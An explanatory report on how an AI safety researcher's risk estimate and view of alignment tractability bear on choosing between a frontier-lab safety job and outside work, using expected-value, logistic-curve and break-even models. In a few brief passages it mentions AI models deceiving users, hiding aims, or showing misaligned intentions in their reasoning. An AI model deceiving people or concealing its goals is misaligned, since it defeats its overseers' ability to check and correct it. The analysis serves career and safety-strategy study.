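# How an AI safety researcher's risk estimate bears on where to work

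## What is the argument, and what terms does it use?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, which many in the field think could include human extinction. Some safety researchers work at the companies that build the most powerful AI models, and others work at nonprofits, universities, government institutes and policy organizations. Even researchers with the same fears disagree about whether a safety job at one of those companies reduces the danger or adds to it.

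A machine-learning researcher who worries about an AI catastrophe might have two job offers. One is from the safety team of a company such as OpenAI, where she would test ways of controlling the company's newest models. The other is from a small organization outside the industry, where she would either work out how governments could regulate such companies or do independent research on models that anyone can use. She wants to take the job that does more to prevent the catastrophe.

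According to one argument, where a safety researcher works should depend on whether she thinks the technical problem can be solved. If she thinks current methods can make AI systems safe, given enough good work, she should join an AI company, because her work would do the most good there. If she thinks the problem is close to hopeless, she should work elsewhere, because at the company she would mostly help build more powerful systems sooner. When many researchers reason this way, the optimists end up at the companies and the pessimists outside them, even if none of them has made a mistake.

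People who have thought hard about whether to work at a company developing advanced AI disagree. In June 2025 Joe Rogero, who writes about AI risk, advised software engineers never to work at one, because he expects most of the safety work there to enable or excuse building stronger models. That November, Joe Carlsmith (2025) announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was leaving a grant-making foundation, where he had studied AI risk since 2019, to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude, because he thought he might do the most good there. By 2026 the debate also covered people already in such jobs. In *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) opens by asking whether worried employees should quit in protest or stay and fight, and acknowledges that the latest round of debate did not settle the question.

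### The terms

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the standard examples, but the list changes. The 2024 update of *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, counted Meta among the leaders and named Mistral and xAI as contenders.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, including when it is more capable than they are, which is where most of the difficulty lies. A developer can check a model's answer to a school algebra problem, but would find it much harder to check a long plan from a system that understands the subject better than any person does. A system with aims of its own might also have reason to hide them. Capabilities are what AI systems can do, and capabilities work enables them to do more.

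A researcher's risk estimate, which people in the field often write as P(doom), is her probability that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. Tractability is how much additional work would improve the chance that alignment succeeds. A high risk estimate does not imply low tractability, though the two are easy to confuse because anyone who thinks alignment is hopeless is likely to have a high risk estimate too. One researcher may put the risk at 50 percent because too few people are doing work that would probably succeed, while another may put it at 50 percent because she sees an even chance that no amount of work would be enough. Despite sharing an estimate, they disagree about how much one more researcher would help.

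In this argument, optimism and pessimism are views about tractability. An optimist thinks that if alignment does not turn out to be easy, good work still has a fair chance of achieving it. A pessimist thinks that in that case it would probably fail whatever technical researchers did in the time available. An optimist can therefore still be badly frightened. Fear alone does not determine where people work. When an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, he accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Key colleagues who kept their jobs publicly endorsed his view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. He and his colleagues may still have estimated the risk differently, and the episode does not show what any of them thought about tractability.

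A researcher's marginal value is the difference between what happens with her and what would happen without her. If she turns the lab down, it will probably hire somebody else, so her contribution there is the gap between her work and the other candidate's, plus the effect of freeing that candidate to work elsewhere. 80,000 Hours thinks this is a weak reason to conclude, as some people do, that taking the job hardly matters. It argues that a job offer is already some evidence that she would do the work better than the next candidate, and that high salaries and fast hiring suggest the labs are short of talent. If that is right, she would be hard to replace, so she would contribute more to safety than a replaceable researcher would, but would also speed up the lab's work more.

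A theory of change is an account of the steps by which a piece of work is supposed to lead to a better outcome. In the lab job, the researcher might find a way to detect when a model is deceiving its users. The lab would then build the method into its next model, and that model would stay under control where an earlier one would not have. In the policy job, she might design an inspection scheme that a government adopts, and companies would then have to stop before building a model they cannot make safe. Either plan fails if any one step fails, and much of the dispute over where to work is about which steps people expect to succeed.

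### The argument, step by step

With those terms in hand, the argument has four premises and two conclusions.

1. The value of a job is its effect on how AI turns out, weighted by probability: for each way the world might be, take the difference the researcher would make there and multiply it by the chance that the world is that way.
2. If alignment is workable, access to frontier models makes safety research count, and frontier labs have that access.
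3. Work in a frontier lab, safety work included, also speeds up capabilities.
4. If alignment is nearly hopeless, safety research achieves next to nothing, and only the speeding-up remains.
5. So a researcher's estimate of whether alignment is workable fixes which workplace is better: a lab for the optimist, somewhere else for the pessimist.
6. So optimists in the labs and pessimists outside them is the pattern that unbiased people would produce.

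Premise 1 is a rule for adding up a job's expected benefits and harms. Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that alignment is workable, and that if it is, her work at the lab would raise the chance of success by one in ten thousand. That part of the job is then worth one in twenty thousand. She subtracts any harm she expects from the job, measured on the same scale, and compares the result with the total for the other offer.

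Not everyone will accept that a decision like this should be made by adding up its expected benefits and harms. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, calls building a thing that might kill everyone "deontologically evil", meaning wrong in itself and not merely because of its consequences, and he demands a very good reason from anyone who carries on. For someone who agrees, and who counts a lab's safety team among the builders, premises 2 to 4 are irrelevant because the decision no longer depends on the risk estimate. 80,000 Hours argues more mildly that common-sense morality gives a researcher a strong reason to avoid a job she believes is harmful overall, even if someone else would do the same work in her place.

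Premise 2 rests on what a lab can give a researcher, which 80,000 Hours lists as stronger models, more computing power, better infrastructure for experiments, more information and stronger collaborators. Some safety research depends on these things, such as testing whether a new model is dangerous, which requires access to that model. But a researcher whose best ideas are theoretical may gain little from more computing power. The argument requires that access helps enough for the researcher to accomplish more at a lab than elsewhere, and there are now many more places to do safety work outside the labs than there used to be.

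The most familiar example of premise 3 is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Researchers widely regard it as an alignment technique because it makes models easier to control. It also made models more useful, which attracts users and further development, so it arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours accepts this but still guesses that a lot of alignment research lowers the risk on balance. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* argues the opposite, on the grounds that techniques for inspecting and aligning models help companies turn them into products, and that a study of dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building new ones. Both accept premise 3, since it requires only some acceleration, but they disagree about how much there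 is and how much harm it does.

Premise 4 is the least obvious of the four. "Nearly hopeless" means that no technical work done in the time available would be enough, so safety research has almost no benefit to offset the harm of speeding up AI development. Even if the catastrophe was coming anyway, speeding up takes away some years that people would otherwise have had. It also takes away time in which governments might agree to slow or halt frontier AI development, a policy called capability restraint. Without any prospect of restraint, the lost years are still a real harm, but the pessimist gives up much less by working at a lab. Her case for going elsewhere therefore relies on a belief missing from the numbered list, that something other than technical research might still work.

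Step 5 follows easily for people at the extremes. Someone certain that alignment is workable can ignore premise 4 and should choose the lab if the benefit of access exceeds the harm of acceleration, while someone certain that alignment is nearly hopeless can ignore premise 2. Most researchers are certain of neither and have to weigh both possibilities, so the sizes of the benefits and harms matter as much as the probabilities. A mild pessimist who thinks that her safety work would be very valuable if it worked at all, and that her effect on the pace of AI would be tiny, may still do better at the lab. Because the premises don't specify these sizes, they establish only that the estimate can influence the decision in either direction, not that it determines the decision.

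The same inference appeared in the 2026 debate over resignations. Alexander had coined the label SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", for the view that worried companies should stop on their own and worried employees should quit, whether they work on capabilities or alignment. In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander objects that a global pause is the best plan but probably won't happen, and that in many of the futures where humanity survives, the race continues and the companies have people inside who care about alignment. Telling all those people to leave gives up that chance of survival, which on this view makes sense only to someone who holds some combination of further assumptions, such as that alignment is highly doomed, or at least highly doomed while the race continues. This is step 5 applied to quitting instead of joining. Mowshowitz disagrees, partly because he thinks people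 who quit while sounding the alarm do have an effect. If so, leaving a lab has a value that isn't included in the numbered argument, and an optimist might have reason to leave too.

### Advice and explanation

Step 5 is advice on how one person should choose between two offers, and it is good advice if following it would lead to better outcomes. Step 6 is an explanation of how the pattern of optimists in the labs and pessimists outside could arise without anyone's judgement going wrong. People who like the argument tend to accept both steps, but either can be right without the other.

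The advice about where to work and the explanation of where researchers do work can be right or wrong independently. Suppose the advice is sound but nobody follows it. Researchers take jobs for the salary, or because a friend works there, and over the next few years they gradually adopt their colleagues' opinions. A survey would then find optimists in the labs and pessimists outside, as the argument predicts, but the explanation that researchers chose jobs according to their beliefs about risk would be false. Now suppose that access to frontier models is worth much less than people think, so optimists would do just as well or better elsewhere. The advice is then wrong. But if researchers reasonably believe that access is valuable and choose jobs accordingly, the explanation is still right, because they sorted themselves by what they sincerely believed.

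The explanation also depends on three conditions that the advice does not. Researchers must choose where to work mainly by expected effect on the outcome, the labs and the outside groups must be willing to hire them on those terms, and researchers must already differ in their estimates without anyone having been careless. The last condition is easy to believe because nobody has yet aligned a system more capable than its makers across the board, so the evidence is indirect and careful people can read it differently.

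In this report, bias means that something other than evidence has shaped a belief. The most commonly suspected causes are pay and colleagues. 80,000 Hours warns that pay at the labs is high enough that some employees find it hard to leave when they think they should, and reports that some people it consulted feared a lab's staff would change a newcomer's mind through sheer influence. It also notes that colleagues may change someone's mind with good arguments, which would not be bias. A researcher who grows more hopeful after a year at Anthropic may have seen experiments that outsiders have not, or she may have been influenced by spending every day with hopeful colleagues, and quite possibly both. The definition also covers people outside the labs. An organization that exists to campaign for a halt has colleagues and funders too, and an employee who came to think alignment was going well would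 find it uncomfortable to work there.

Wanting money is not in itself a bias in this sense. A researcher might think the lab job does little good, say so, and take it for the salary. Premise 1 leaves out her motive, but her belief about alignment may be accurate. The salary would bias her if it made her more hopeful about alignment. An outsider could not then tell her apart from a colleague who was hopeful first and joined because of it. So step 6, even if true, cannot show that anyone is unbiased. It describes what unbiased researchers would do, but biased ones could end up working in the same places.

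## Does the decision turn on how likely catastrophe is, or on how much one researcher can change it?

Researchers comparing their views on AI usually start with their risk estimates, but the value of a job also depends on how much one more researcher can reduce the risk. Her work may change little because the problem is too hard, or because things will probably go well without her. A simple formula relates the level of risk to the effect of her work.

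### The logistic curve

Let p be the chance that alignment succeeds, and suppose for simplicity that catastrophe happens if and only if alignment fails. The risk estimate is then 1 − p. Actual estimates also cover other dangers, such as people deliberately misusing AI. The odds of success are p / (1 − p), so a 50 percent chance means odds of 1 to 1, and a 1 percent chance means odds of 1 to 99. The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is zero when success and failure are equally likely, and it rises by the same amount every time the odds double.

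The logistic model assumes that the log-odds equal effort minus difficulty, with both on a common scale:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = effort − difficulty

Writing x for effort minus difficulty and solving for p gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The graph is an S-shaped curve, almost flat near zero when effort falls far short of difficulty, steepest where the two are equal, and almost flat again near one. Its slope is e^(−x) / (1 + e^(−x))², which equals p(1 − p). If one researcher's work adds a small amount d to the log-odds, it raises the chance of success by about p(1 − p)d.

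| Chance of success (p) | Risk estimate | Gain from a small push d | Effect of doubling the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | about 0.01d | 1% becomes 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09d | 10% becomes 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25d | 50% becomes 67% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09d | 90% becomes 95% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | about 0.01d | 99% becomes 99.5% |

If d is 0.001, meaning that she improves the odds of success by a tenth of a percent, she adds 1 in 4,000 to the chance of success when it starts at 50 percent, but only about 1 in 100,000 when it starts at 1 percent or 99 percent. On this model, someone who puts the risk at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 99 percent should agree that one more technical researcher makes very little difference. The value of the work rises with the risk estimate up to 50 percent and then falls.

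### Where the curve comes from

This debate's use of the curve goes back to *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, a nonprofit, and was among the first people to work on alignment. In the dialogue, Amber has invested in a company that wants to use drones to trade goods in poor countries. Its head, Mr. Topaz, sees no need to worry that people might trick the drones out of their money. Amber asks Coral, a security expert, to give him some tips, and argues that raising the chance of a secure product from 0 to 10 percent would be very valuable.

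Coral replies that hard work does not add percentage points like that. The odds against this project are 1,000,000 to 1, and tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, which still rounds to a 0.0 percent chance. If a project had a 15 percent chance, she would gladly look for ways to raise it to 30 or 80 percent. (By the formula, the same fivefold improvement in odds would raise that chance to 47 percent.) These numbers are illustrations in a piece of fiction, and Yudkowsky offers no data showing that real projects follow the curve.

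The curve also implies that when success is already very unlikely, a harmful action can lower its probability only slightly. Later in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Coral says that a competitor could panic Mr. Topaz into rushing, which might cut his chance of success tenfold, though both figures round to 0.0 percent. If acceleration did harm only by giving alignment researchers less time, a pessimist would have almost as little reason to avoid a lab job as to take one. To argue against the job, she would have to point to some other harm, such as lost years of life or a lost opportunity for capability restraint.

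According to *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Yudkowsky later concluded that humanity was very likely doomed and advised people to maximize the log-odds of survival. On that measure, raising the chance of survival from one in a million to two in a million counts about as much as raising it from 33 percent to 50 percent. The advice does no harm when someone is choosing between two ways of raising the same overall chance, because whichever raises the log-odds more also raises the chance more. It may also keep people working when the percentages all round to zero. But a researcher comparing alignment work with something else, such as a policy job, has to convert log-odds back into probability first, and when survival is very unlikely, even doubling the odds adds very little probability.

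Others place humanity much higher on the curve. The grant-maker Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Success without dignity*, a reply to this kind of despair, "We aren’t stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve." He thinks things could still go many different ways, and that extra effort is most valuable when they could.

### Two people who both say 50 percent

A researcher does not know how difficult alignment is, so she cannot read p off the curve. Her overall chance of success is the average of p over all the ways the world might be, and the value of her work is the average of p(1 − p)d over the same possibilities. Two people can agree on the overall chance of success and still differ greatly on the value of the work.

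Suppose Ana and Ben both put the risk at 50 percent. Ana thinks the chance of success is 50 percent in every world she considers possible, so her work adds 0.25d. Ben thinks the chance is either 99 percent or 1 percent and considers the two equally likely. In either case, his work adds only about 0.01d. Ana and Ben would give the same answer in a survey about risk, but Ana expects about 25 times as much from one more researcher as Ben does.

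Ana and Ben remain nearly as far apart when the researcher's effect is larger. If someone could double the odds of success in every world, Ana's estimate would rise from 50 percent to 67, while Ben's would rise to just under 51. In general, the average of p(1 − p) equals P(1 − P) minus the variance of p, where P is the overall chance of success and the variance measures how much p differs from one possible world to another. Ana's variance is zero, so her average is 0.25. Ben's variance is 0.24, so his average is only about 0.01. This comparison assumes that a researcher adds the same d in every world. If Ben expected to be far more productive in the hard world, the gap would shrink.

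Multiplying the average stakes by the average chance of success can easily give the wrong answer here. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* gives the example of a box that contains one of two puzzles, chosen by a coin flip. One pays $1,000, but anyone who tries it for an hour has less than a 0.1 percent chance of solving it. The other is trivially easy and pays $1. An hour spent on the box is worth less than a dollar, because the large prize comes only with the nearly impossible puzzle. Multiplying the average prize of about $500 by the average chance of success, about a half, would instead give $250. Ben is in much the same position, because he can do little to prevent catastrophe in the world where it is likely, and there is little risk left for him to reduce in the other.

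### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) describes three scenarios for how hard alignment might be. In the optimistic one, existing techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback are largely sufficient for alignment, and the main dangers include misuse and shifts in power between countries. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

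These scenarios correspond roughly to what this report calls easy, workable and near-hopeless worlds. The near-hopeless category is a little broader than Anthropic's pessimistic scenario because it includes worlds where a solution exists but researchers would not find it in time. A researcher's workable share is the probability she gives to workable worlds, divided by the combined probability she gives to workable and near-hopeless ones. Ana's workable share is 100 percent and Ben's is zero, so Ana is an optimist and Ben is a pessimist even though their risk estimates are the same.

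Anthropic expects safety research to have the most effect in the intermediate scenario, and the formula gives the same result. When a reader asked how likely each scenario was, an Anthropic employee declined to give an official answer, but said that opinion in the company averaged out to a roughly uniform spread across the scenarios, since there was no real evidence yet. Suppose each scenario has a probability of one third, and the chance of success is 50 percent in the intermediate scenario and 99 and 1 percent in the other two. The overall risk is then 50 percent, and the work adds 0.09d to the chance of success, about 93 percent of it from the intermediate scenario.

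If a researcher becomes more pessimistic and shifts her probabilities to 10 percent for the optimistic scenario, 33 for the intermediate and 57 for the pessimistic, her risk estimate rises to 73 percent. The value of her technical work is still 0.09d, because she has only moved probability between scenarios where that work does little. But her workable share has fallen from 50 percent to 37, which matters for choosing a job if she thinks acceleration does the most harm in near-hopeless worlds.

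Researchers cannot easily find out which scenario they are in. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until somebody has built very powerful systems. More than two years later, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger took a similar view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He considered most current language models pretty well aligned but still put substantial probability on alignment being as hard as the Apollo program or harder. He argued that people can still check what today's models do by reading their outputs, and that the misaligned behavior found so far has been easy to spot, partly because the models wrote out their bad intentions in their reasoning. In his view, the hard problems, such as overseeing a system whose work nobody can follow, had mostly not come up yet. On his account, one would expect models to behave well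 at this stage whether alignment is easy or much harder, so their good behavior should not make a pessimist much more hopeful.

Some readers of Anthropic's announcement objected to its plan because an action that suits one scenario can do harm in another. One argued that training ever larger models quickly is fine if alignment is nearly automatic, but very risky if it is nearly impossible or if models start deceiving people abruptly. Anthropic's case for working with large models is partly that they behave in ways nobody predicted. The same reader thought such surprises were a reason to stop and study existing models first, and gave the example that a slight increase in size can take a model from almost no correct answers on three-digit addition to 80 percent. Another reader said that even a pessimistic scenario with a probability of about 33 percent is a lot to accelerate towards.

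Anthropic's answer is what it calls a portfolio approach. It does not bet on one scenario but runs a mix of projects, some meant to improve the odds in the intermediate scenario and others to detect the pessimistic one and raise the alarm. The employee in the discussion added that the easier worlds offered a lot to gain, perhaps a rise from a 20 percent chance of success to 30, and that trying simple techniques first was the way to learn whether they fail. (The same improvement in the odds, starting from 1 percent, would reach only 1.7 percent.)

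This is a good answer for research projects, because a company can put one team on simple techniques and another on looking for hidden deception. Scaling can't be divided this way, because if Anthropic trains a larger model, it does so in whichever world turns out to be real. Anthropic defends scaling with a further argument, that if large models are dangerous, only work on large models will produce convincing evidence of it. The company would need that evidence before the models became dangerous, and its own warning about how the worst case might look is a reason to doubt that it will have it in time. A researcher choosing a job has the same difficulty, because she can divide her time between projects suited to different worlds but can't work at the lab only in the worlds where that helps.

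Her work matters mostly in workable worlds, but that is not a good reason to assume that she lives in one. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Amber makes a similar move when she proposes to assume that everything Coral has told her is false, because otherwise she is unlikely to win. Coral can just about imagine a person doing this once in a lifetime, and thinks that anyone who makes a habit of it will soon be planning for a world that does not exist. Premise 1 of the argument doesn't support Amber's proposal either, since any harm in the other worlds still counts.

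### If success needs a threshold of work

It is not obvious what Ana's "even odds in every world" could mean, since alignment has some fixed difficulty and the field will either do enough work in time or not. In 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a model for problems of unknown difficulty that helps to make sense of it. He supposed that D units of work solve a problem completely and that anything less achieves nothing. Anyone who knew D would see a sudden step from failure to success, but for someone who is unsure of D, the chance of success rises smoothly as the work goes on.

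In this model, the risk estimate is the probability that D exceeds the total work the field will do in time. The value of one more researcher is the probability that D falls in the narrow gap between that total and the total with her work included. Ana thinks D is probably close to what the field will manage, so a little more work could change the outcome. Ben thinks D is either far below what the field will manage or far above it.

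The logistic curve follows from this model only if uncertainty about D has one particular bell-like shape. For cases where people don't know even the order of magnitude of D, Cotton-Barratt preferred to spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale between a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest plausible difficulty y. After z units of work, the chance of success is then ln(z/x) / ln(y/x), and one more unit adds 1 / (z × ln(y/x)). Each doubling of the work adds the same amount to the chance of success, whether that chance started at 10 percent or 80 percent. The wider the range between x and y, the less each unit adds.

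We can try this out with some published guesses. *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026), which relies on AI models for its rough counts, estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and that all rocketry up to and including the Apollo program took about 3.5 million. It estimates that people have done something like 10,000 person-years of AI safety work so far and that the job is perhaps 10 to 20 percent done. Suppose that alignment could take anything from 15,000 to 3.5 million person-years, and that the field will do 50,000 before it is too late. The chance of success would then be 22 percent, and one extra person-year would raise it by about 1 in 270,000.

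If the field does 100,000 person-years instead, the chance of success rises to 35 percent, but an extra person-year now adds only about 1 in 550,000 to it. The researcher is less worried, and her work is worth half as much because she is joining a larger field. On the logistic curve, with d unchanged, the same improvement from 22 percent to 35 would make her work worth about a third more. So the two models differ on whether her work gains or loses value, and nobody has the evidence to say which fits alignment better.

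The two models differ most when success is very unlikely. On the logistic curve, a researcher facing a one-in-a-million chance of success contributes 250,000 times less than one facing even odds. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that if each doubling of effort is equally useful, the problems people analyze differ in tractability by a factor of only 100 to 1,000. Someone who accepts this argument should be slower to dismiss technical work as worthless.

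In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky described something close to a threshold. He wrote that anyone who could make a powerful AI system less than certain to kill everybody could probably get the danger below 5 percent with only slightly more effort. Going from a 99 percent risk to 5 percent takes a nearly 1,900-fold improvement in the odds, so if a little extra effort is enough, the curve must be extremely steep. Few levels of difficulty would then leave the outcome uncertain. Someone who agreed with him that the curve is steep but had no idea where the steep part was would think much as Ben does.

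A low risk estimate limits the value of technical work whatever the shape of the curve, because a researcher who puts the risk at 1 percent cannot reduce it by more than one percentage point. If she puts it at 99 percent, a discovery could still remove most of the danger, so a pessimist who thinks her research would achieve almost nothing must have some reason to believe that she and her colleagues will not make such a discovery.

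## At what estimate does a job inside a lab stop being the better choice?

The logistic curve and the threshold model both measure only the value of technical work. A researcher with two job offers also has to count the harm she would do at the lab by speeding up capabilities and the good she would do in the other job. Both may depend on how hard alignment turns out to be, so she has to estimate them for each level of difficulty and weight the estimates by how likely each level is.

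### The break-even formula

Let w be the probability she gives to workable worlds and h the probability she gives to near-hopeless ones. The rest belongs to easy worlds, where, to keep things simple, neither job makes any difference. Five more letters stand for changes in the chance of avoiding catastrophe:

- b is what her safety research at the lab adds in workable worlds. In near-hopeless worlds it adds nothing.
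- cW and cH are the acceleration costs of the lab job in workable and near-hopeless worlds.
- gW and gH are what the outside job adds in workable and near-hopeless worlds. Since technical work fails in near-hopeless worlds, gH has to come from something else, such as capability restraint.

All five cover only the difference she makes herself. A lab can do harm overall while one member of its safety team does good. Carlsmith thought Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, but he did not think it had to be for him to work there, as long as his own work would do more good than harm.

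The two jobs are then worth

inside = w(b − cW) − h × cH

outside = w × gW + h × gH

The inside job is better when the first line exceeds the second. Collecting the w terms on one side and the h terms on the other gives

w(b − cW − gW) > h(cH + gH)

and if the bracket on the left is positive, dividing through gives

w/h > (cH + gH) / (b − cW − gW)

The denominator is the lab job's lead over the outside job in workable worlds, after subtracting the harm from acceleration. The numerator is how far the lab job falls behind in near-hopeless worlds. If the denominator is zero or negative, the lab job has no lead even in workable worlds, so it isn't the better choice whatever the researcher believes about alignment.

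A break-even ratio T corresponds to a workable share of T / (1 + T), so a ratio of 1 means a share of 50 percent. The probability of easy worlds doesn't appear in the formula. If a researcher becomes more confident that alignment is easy, and lowers the probabilities of the other two kinds of world by the same proportion, both jobs lose value but the better one stays better. The ranking could change if one of the jobs also did some good in easy worlds, for instance by preventing people from misusing an AI system that does what it is told.

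### Two researchers

Here are some invented numbers, in chances per million: b = 10, cW = 1, cH = 2, gW = 2 and gH = 4. If alignment is workable, her research at the lab raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 10 in a million, and her effect on the pace of AI lowers it by 1 in a million. The break-even ratio is (2 + 4) / (10 − 1 − 2) = 6/7, which corresponds to a workable share of 46 percent.

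Others have guessed at numbers of this size. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* defines a microdoom as a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, and estimates how many of them one additional career in the field would prevent. If growing the field from 350 people to 10,000 cut the risk by 10 percentage points, and everyone contributed equally, each career would prevent about 10. A second model, with diminishing returns, gives 49. The essay calls both models extremely naive, and neither subtracts anything for acceleration, so they are not evidence that b is 10.

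Dividing what the whole field might achieve by the number of people in it can easily overstate b. *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* originally did this, and a reader objected that 500 researchers would have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would have, so the last person to join adds less than the average. The author added a correction. Another reader doubted that returns always diminish, because a whole organization might solve a problem that no single brilliant researcher could.

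Now take two researchers who both accept the invented numbers. (They are not Ana and Ben, whose beliefs were different.)

| | Researcher A | Researcher B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy worlds | 60% | 0% |
| Workable worlds | 10% | 70% |
| Near-hopeless worlds | 30% | 30% |
| Workable share | 25% | 70% |
| Value of the inside job | 0.3 | 5.7 |
| Value of the outside job | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Risk estimate, if half of workable worlds end badly | 35% | 65% |

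For A, the inside job is worth 0.1 × 9 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.3, and the outside job is worth 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.4. A should therefore work outside the labs, while B should work inside one, even though B thinks a catastrophe is nearly twice as likely as A does. Anyone who looked only at their risk estimates, and assumed that the researcher with the higher estimate should avoid the labs, would give both of them the wrong advice.

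A and B both put 30 percent on near-hopeless worlds and disagree only about the other 70 percent. A thinks most of those other worlds will be fine without her help, so her technical work would do little good, and she still has to worry about doing harm in the worlds where alignment fails. B thinks the outcome in all of that 70 percent depends on good work. Real people can be in B's position. Carlsmith, for example, joined Anthropic while putting a double-digit probability on AI destroying humanity's future.

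### Changing the numbers

| Change to the invented numbers | Break-even ratio | Break-even workable share | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 46% | outside | inside |
| Acceleration costs tripled (cW = 3, cH = 6) | 2 | 67% | outside | inside |
| Lab research worth half as much (b = 5) | 3 | 75% | outside | outside |
| Lab research worth much less (b = 3) | none | none | outside | outside |
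| Outside work useless in near-hopeless worlds (gH = 0) | 0.29 | 22% | inside | inside |
| Nothing matters in near-hopeless worlds (cH = gH = 0) | 0 | 0% | inside | inside |

Tripling the harm from acceleration turns A's lab job from a small benefit into a net harm of 1.1 in a million, and cuts B's lead from 3.1 to 0.5. Halving b has a larger effect and makes the outside job better even for B. People who agree on how hard alignment is can still reach opposite conclusions about the job if they disagree on either of two factual questions: how much a lab's models and computing power add to safety research, and how much that research speeds up capabilities.

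In the last two rows A moves into the lab, although she is no more hopeful about alignment than before. If outside work achieves nothing in near-hopeless worlds, her outside job is worth 0.2 and the lab job is worth 0.1 more. If acceleration also does no harm in those worlds, the lab is better for anyone who gives workable worlds any probability. Someone who gives workable worlds 1 percent and near-hopeless worlds 99 percent would expect to add 0.09 in a million inside the lab and 0.02 in a million outside.

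The harm from acceleration, cH, and the outside benefit, gH, will probably rise and fall together, because both depend largely on whether capability restraint is possible. If there is no prospect of restraint, gH is probably close to zero, and cH includes little more than the lost years of life. A researcher who counts those years has to convert them into the same units as gH. Someone who has no hope for either alignment or politics therefore has only a weak reason to avoid the labs.

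The formula also assumes that nobody can work for restraint from inside a lab, but Carlsmith thinks labs are well placed to promote it in several ways, such as sharing credible evidence of danger and supporting appropriate regulation. If an employee could help with that, the benefit would be subtracted from cH. A benefit of 2 in a million would cancel cH and lower the break-even share from 46 percent to 36. That is still not low enough to make the lab job better for A, whose outside job would be worth 1.4 against 0.9 inside.

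### Different people, different talents

So far, b and g have been the same for everyone. In practice, one researcher may be very good at running experiments on large models but bad at explaining anything to a legislator, and another may be the reverse.

Economists have a standard model for choices like this, which goes back to *Some Thoughts on the Distribution of Earnings* (Roy, 1951). Roy imagined workers who choose between fishing and hunting, each with some skill at both. *Comparative Advantage, Self-Selection, and the Roy Model* (Autor, 2026) explains that a worker who wants the higher income chooses by comparative advantage, meaning how much better he is at one occupation than at the other, given what each pays. His absolute advantage, meaning how good he is compared with other workers, doesn't determine his choice, so even the best fisherman may hunt if he is further ahead of other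 workers at hunting.

The same can happen to a safety researcher. A researcher might give workable and near-hopeless worlds 40 percent each. With the original numbers, the lab job is worth 2.8 to her and the outside job 2.4, so she should go inside. A more gifted colleague with the same beliefs would do twice as much good and twice as much harm inside, and would have three times the effect outside. The lab job is worth 5.6 to the colleague and the outside job 7.2, so the colleague should work outside and the lab should hire the first researcher, even though the colleague would have twice the effect there.

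Differences in talent can easily outweigh differences in belief. All else equal, A should switch to the lab once her b exceeds 21, and B should leave it if his falls below about 5.6, so a fourfold gap in ability at lab research is enough to reverse which of them should work there. One version of the estimate in *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* assumes, without measuring it, that a tenth of the people produce 90 percent of the results. In that version, a typical professional prevents between 10 and 270 microdooms. Talents also tend to go together, and doubling both b and g changes the comparison much less than doubling b alone. Autor lists the correlation between skills among the factors that determine who does what in Roy's model.

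Workers' choice of occupation depends on what it pays as well as on their skills. Heckman (2023), in *Overview*, plots workers by their skill in two sectors and draws a line between those who choose one and those who choose the other. When skill in the second sector starts to earn more, the line shifts and the workers nearest to it change sector. Something similar could happen here if a government created an AI inspectorate and work outside the labs became twice as useful. The break-even workable share would rise from 46 to 67 percent, and researchers whose estimates fall between those figures should leave the labs, even without learning anything new about alignment.

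A safety researcher has to guess at b and g because her pay doesn't measure how much she reduces the risk of extinction, whereas Roy's fisherman knows what his catch sells for. The alternatives can also be harder to judge than the offer she has. Much of Carlsmith's uncertainty about his own move to Anthropic was about whether he might do more valuable work elsewhere, and he thought this was a more likely reason for him to leave one day than the ethics of working at an AI company.

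### If the lab would hire someone else

Either job is worth less if someone nearly as good would otherwise have taken it. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours apologizes for sometimes oversimplifying this point in its early advice, which may have put people off jobs at good organizations. A person's true effect is smaller than the direct effect of her work, but it is hard to know how much smaller, and a large harm would still be large if it were halved.

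The formula already allows for replaceability in principle, since b, g and the costs are all differences from what would have happened without her. Suppose the invented numbers are direct effects instead, and half of what she would do at the lab, good and bad, would have happened anyway. The break-even ratio then rises from 6/7 to 2, as it did when the acceleration costs tripled. If half of her outside work would have happened anyway too, every term halves and the ratio is 6/7 again. So replaceability makes both jobs less valuable, but it favors one only if she is easier to replace in the other.

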